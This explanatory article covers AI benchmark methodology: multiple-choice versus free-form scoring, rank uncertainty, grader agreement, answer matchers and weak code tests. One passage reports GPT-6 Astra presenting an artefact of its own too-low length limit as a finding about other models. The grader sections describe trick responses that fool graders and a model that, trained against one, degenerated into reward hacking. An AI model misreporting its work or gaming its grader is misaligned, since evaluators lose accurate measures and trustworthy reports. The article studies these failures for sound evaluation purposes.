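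Removing the answer options can lower a benchmark's top scores and leave room for improvement. In Chandak and colleagues' test, the best score on GPQA-Diamond dropped to 60% without options, and they argue that old benchmarks can keep measuring progress if developers convert them this way. When Chen later tested newer models without options, the best score was 77%. The 17-point rise isn't a clean measure of progress, because Chen used all the questions and stricter grading, but a rise that large would have been impossible if the scores had started above 90%.

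Ranks become unstable when models are bunched together, and small tests make this worse. Suppose model A answers 180 of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 176, for scores of 90% and 88%. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.88 × 0.12/200) ≈ 0.031

The 95% interval for A's lead is 2 ± 6.1 points, which runs from 4 points behind to 8 points ahead.

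Since both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison is more precise. Suppose both are right on 168 questions, only A is right on 12, only B is right on 8, and both are wrong on 12. The 180 questions on which they agree don't help to separate them. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so the interval shrinks to 2 ± 4.4 points and still includes zero. A was right on 12 of the 20 questions on which the models differed, and 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly half the time. At the same rate of disagreement, it would take about 960 questions for a 2-point lead to exceed its margin of error.

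Removing the options ranks models better only if it also spreads out their scores, as it did for the news chatbots. If both models lose 25 points, they score 65% and 63%, and by the first calculation the standard error rises from 3.1 to 4.8 points, because scores near 50% vary more from sample to sample. The same 2-point lead is then weaker evidence. If they score 70% and 62% instead, the lead is 1.7 standard errors, up from 0.6.

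### What recent rankings are based on

The headline results in recent launches of leading models mostly come from tests without answer options. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, leads with 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It also reports 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks. The Qwen Team, however, still reported four multiple-choice tests for its 2026 coding model. Three of the four OpenAI results are at or near the maximum, so tests without options can saturate too.

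Other choices in the set-up can matter as much as the format. According to Fortune (2026), the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 confirmed a model's score of 99.9% for a run with a particularly powerful set of tools. With the benchmark's standard tools, the same model scored 63%. That 37-point difference is larger than most format gaps that researchers have measured.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its 90% intervals for several leading models from 2024 and 2025 are about 3 to 5 points wide, so small leads on the index are uncertain. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164. By late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Fable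 5.1 at 166.

Epoch AI has also compared models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of the requirements for a human employee's work that a model's work meets. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues still count that as failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the length limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented this as a finding about the models.

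In November, Epoch AI again tested six models on its own work, including the successors of these two. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the index.

The index and the work tasks differ in subject, length, tools and grading, and the index includes many tests without answer options, so comparing them does not test multiple choice against free-form answers. The result does show that a model can lead a benchmark index and still fall short of what an employer expects, though the tasks all came from one organisation. A high overall rank on professional tasks can also hide weak areas. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to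 law, despite doing badly at software engineering.

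## Which scoring methods agree with expert grading

A scoring method can get a model's average right while misjudging individual answers. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and a grader passes 50 answers, the grader could in principle be wrong about all 100. Finding out requires comparing the grader's verdict on each answer with a trusted verdict, such as an expert's.

### Agreement beyond chance

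The share of matching verdicts is a poor measure of agreement, because a useless grader can do well on it. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with the expert 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's pi, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

π = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed share of matching verdicts. Pe is the share that would match if both graders passed answers at random, at the average of their two pass rates, m, so Pe = m² + (1 − m)². A pi of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The grader that passes everything gets −0.18.

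The next table applies this to Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest MATH problems, where the model scored about 24 points higher when it was given answer options. The counts are per 100 problems and are calculated from the published figures.

| | Written answer correct | Written answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picked the right option** | 47 | 29 | 76 |
| **Picked a wrong option** | 5 | 19 | 24 |
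| **Total** | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The two results match on 47 + 19 = 66 problems, so Po is 0.66. The average pass rate is 0.64, so Pe is 0.64² + 0.36², or 0.54. Pi is therefore (0.66 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54) = 0.26.

Cohen's kappa, a better-known measure, would be 0.31 here. It calculates chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate, so for the same number of matching verdicts, kappa is higher when the two pass rates are further apart. Multiple choice would therefore get a higher kappa because it overestimates the model.

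### Results on maths problems

For MATH, the trusted verdict comes from a program that checks whether the written answer is mathematically equal to the reference. Chandak and colleagues compared six ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B with it:

| Scoring method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| LLM judge (DeepSeek V3) | 0.72 |
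| Answer matching (Qwen3-1.7B) | 0.97 |
| Answer matching (DeepSeek V3) | 0.98 |

DeepSeek V3 appears twice, and the two entries differ only in whether it saw the reference answer. A model about 400 times smaller also graded far better with the reference than DeepSeek V3 did without it.

Judging each option separately gives the best example of a misleading average. This method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the true 52%, but its pi of 0.43 means that the method graded more than a quarter of the problems incorrectly.

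Lucky guesses explain only part of the low pi for multiple choice. If the model had picked the right option whenever it could write the answer, and guessed among four options otherwise, pi would have been about 0.75.

The comparison puts multiple choice at a disadvantage, though, because the judge and the matchers graded the written answers themselves, while the multiple-choice result came from a separate attempt at the problem. Two written attempts by the same model wouldn't agree perfectly either, so their level of agreement would be a fairer upper limit for multiple choice than 1.

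The trusted verdict applies to the written answer, so a pi of 0.26 measures how well picking the right answer to a problem predicts writing one. It isn't an error rate for the multiple-choice key, which is almost always right about which option is correct. The difference between picking and writing matters if people will use the model to write answers, but it doesn't make multiple choice a worse test of picking them.

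### Results with human graders

No program can reliably mark the written answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond questions, so two of the researchers graded them by hand. Four models each answered 200 MMLU-Pro questions and 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, which makes 800 and 792 responses, though the paper gives 800 for both. The agreement figures cover only the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that passed the filter described earlier.

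The graders used web searches and calculators, and accepted numerical answers within 1% of the reference. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question, which came with four responses to grade.

Answer matching again agreed best with the human verdicts, followed by LLM judges. Multiple choice and judging each option separately were further behind. Llama 4 Scout was the best matcher. Larger matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close.

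The study design partly explains the matcher's high agreement with the graders. The questions were too specialised for the graders to solve, so they compared each response with the reference answer, as a matcher does. High agreement therefore shows that a model can make this comparison in their place, but not that the reference is right. An LLM judge that correctly rejected a faulty reference would get a lower agreement score.

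Scoring errors can make the format gap look smaller or larger, depending on whether the scorer accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini acted as judges, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted. These errors raise the free-form score and make the gap look smaller. A matcher can instead make the gap look larger by rejecting correct answers. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a human checked 200 of a matcher's verdicts on free-form medical answers and disagreed with seven. In six of those, the matcher had rejected an answer that the human would have credited.

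Answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice when Chandak and colleagues evaluated 17 models, and it could cost less with Llama 4 Scout as the matcher. Models write longer responses when they see options, and comparing two short answers adds little to the cost. This cost comparison only holds for models that reason in writing. Reading a letter from a model's probabilities still takes far less time, as the 13-minute version of GSM8K showed.

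### How matchers fail

Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could trick the matcher. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tried three low-effort tactics: padding the answer, hedging with several answers when unsure, and giving the correct answer before contradicting it. Nearly all of these lowered the score.

The exception was a very small matcher, Gemma 2 2B, which inflated scores on GPQA-Diamond and sometimes passed every answer in a group. Matchers that graded answers only as "correct" or "incorrect" were more robust than those that gave partial credit. On GPQA-Diamond, hedging turned a fail into a pass on at most 9% of questions, but raised a partial-credit score on 13% to 49%. The partial-credit range counts even tiny increases, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

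Those tactics were fixed in advance, and deliberately searching for weaknesses reveals worse ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic graders used in training. In one study, responses consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled Llama 3 70B 81% of the time on average and GPT-4o 15% of the time. When developers trained a model against a grader with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The survey defines such graders as models that compare a response with a reference, so having a reference doesn't prevent the problem.

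*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced students' answers with the single word "solution", and the grader still gave full or partial credit 9.6% of the time. It sometimes justified this by attributing reasoning from the reference answer to the student, which suggests how an answer with no content can pass.

Adding more graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), all five AI graders gave full marks to 13 answers that a human had given zero, and some such errors remained even when the graders had the correct solution. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the opposite shared error, in which graders that rely only on the reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference leaves out.

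Rule-based checkers are harder to fool but reject more correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that these checkers almost never accept a wrong maths answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

Answer matching also requires either a question with only one correct answer, however it is worded, or a reference list of every correct answer. Chandak and colleagues consider it unsuitable for translation, summaries, proofs and code, where good answers can differ too much.

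### What code tests catch and miss

Running a program can expose errors that a reader would overlook, but only if one of the tests triggers them. Gupta and Joshi report that giving HumanEval 80 times as many tests lowered scores by up to 29%.

The same problem affects SWE-bench Verified, in which AI agents try to fix 500 real issues in existing software. Its tests come from the developers' own fixes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches (code changes) that had passed the original tests. Of these patches, 2,184, about 20%, failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

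One task was to change how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so 25 patches passed without converting the password to text. They would have failed on a password stored as a number.

Tests can also be too strict. Another Django issue is about a date field that crashes when somebody enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", which isn't specified in the issue, so a patch that prevents the crash but returns the original input fails. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to look for such tests and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 30 best submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the other tasks.

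Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests, and 61% of 2,186 rejected patches passed. Counting these as correct would raise each submission's score by 7 to 12 points. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because 29% of rejected patches also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither language model had flagged.

Stronger tests can introduce the same fault. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, Yu and colleagues first wrote new tests that depended on details of the reference patch, then revised or removed them. For MBPP, the original tests accepted 15% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of those accepted programs were wrong. The error in a code score, in either direction, can therefore be as large as many of the score gaps between formats.

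### Keeping multiple choice usable

Some researchers would rather fix multiple choice than replace it. In their paper on its flaws, Balepur and colleagues propose two formats from education. One is a short written answer without options, the format that answer matching grades. In the other, the model picks an option and explains why. For example, a model asked what heat, light and sound are forms of might pick "fuel" but explain that all three are forms of energy. The explanation shows that the model knows the answer even though it picked the wrong option.

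*Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, tested 21 models on GPQA and 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. The models had to pick the right answer and justify their verdict on every option. Scores fell by 10 to 45 points.

It's hard to know how much of that drop reflects bad reasoning, because grading an explanation is much harder than checking an answer against a key. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), no model matched the experts' marks on more than 38% of students' maths solutions, while human graders agreed with each other on 82%. Explanations written by models may be easier for models to grade, but a benchmark that requires explanations still needs its own check of the grading against experts.

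Balepur and colleagues also suggest taking points off for wrong answers and letting the model abstain. With four options and a penalty of a third of a point, blind guessing earns nothing on average. A model that can rule out one option still gains an average of a ninth of a point by guessing, so discouraging such guesses would take a larger penalty. Balepur and colleagues note that this kind of scoring is rare in exams for people because it can cause stress, which they don't consider a problem for language models.

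A simpler change is to show the options only after the model has finished reasoning. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-form performance when the test was run this way.

Answer pooling makes the list of options itself harder. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, merge the options from several questions about the same text into one list. Five four-option questions produce a list of 20, and the model must assign a different option to each question. This lowers the chance of guessing all five correctly from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million, and grading still needs only an answer key.

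With pooled options, a model should lose points only if it had been ruling out three weak distractors instead of recognising the right answer, since it now has 19 alternatives to rule out. On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 24. When the extra options came from unrelated texts, the models did at least as well as on the original test, so the longer list alone didn't cause the losses. Pooling still tests recognition, so it can't replace a written answer.

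Better questions would help every version of the multiple-choice format. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 12 benchmarks for leaked questions, shortcuts and writing errors. They estimate that 47% of TruthfulQA appears online and that every HellaSwag item breaks at least two rules for writing exam questions. Leaked questions tended to raise scores, while writing errors tended to lower them and changed the ranking of models. They also found that MMLU-Pro's extra distractors made the test harder but left some questions with implausible options or several correct answers. These estimates are rough because the best checker agreed with human annotators on only about 80% of the shortcut and writing labels.

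### When choosing is the real task

Multiple choice is the right test when the model's task is to choose. For example, a hospital may need to assign each patient one of five levels of urgency, or a software team may need to pick which of six candidate patches to merge. Balepur and colleagues give ranking search results and comparing answers as other examples. They estimate that about 7% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something, so the format fits a small part of what people ask for.

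To match the real choice, the test should then use wrong patches that agents actually produced, and it should include cases where no patch works if these occur in practice. When Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answers to some questions and allowed models to respond with "none", seven of the eight open models still picked an option at least 87% of the time. A test that always includes a correct patch would not detect this weakness.

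### What an evaluation report should disclose

A reader can interpret a score in either format, or a gap between them, only if the report includes the following:

- **Options:** how many there were, who or what wrote the distractors, how the evaluator ordered them, and the score for each position of the correct answer.
- **Unparsed answers:** how many there were in each format and how the evaluator counted them. Molfese and colleagues showed that the extraction method alone can change the result.
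- **Chance:** the raw score and the chance-corrected score.
- **Paired results:** scores on the same questions without options, a table of how often the two formats disagreed, and the number of questions dropped because they made no sense without their options.
- **Grader:** the model and its version, the prompt, whether it saw a reference answer, and its error rates on a sample that people also graded. For code, the report should say where the tests came from and whether anyone checked them.

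Evaluators can use the grader's error rates to correct the score, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects:

corrected score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

One model grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 16% of correct maths answers and accepted 34% of wrong ones, so its sensitivity was 0.84 and its specificity 0.66. If it gives a score of 59%, the corrected score is (0.59 − 0.34)/0.50, or 50%. The chance correction for multiple choice is a special case of this formula. A four-option test gives credit for every question the model can answer and, through guessing, for a quarter of those it can't, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity 0.75.

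The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample it is based on. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to report the sample's size, the confidence intervals, and whether they used the same error rates for every model. A grader may be more lenient with one model's answers than with another's. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias left after the correction can rank the wrong one higher.

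*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) documents its grading well. It names the answer grader, lists the settings, including the random seed, and reports how the grader handled constructed cases, such as answers that were off by one. The grader made three errors on these cases, all on empty answers. Constructed cases are easy to make, but they can't replace a human-graded sample because they don't cover the many ways a model might word a correct answer.
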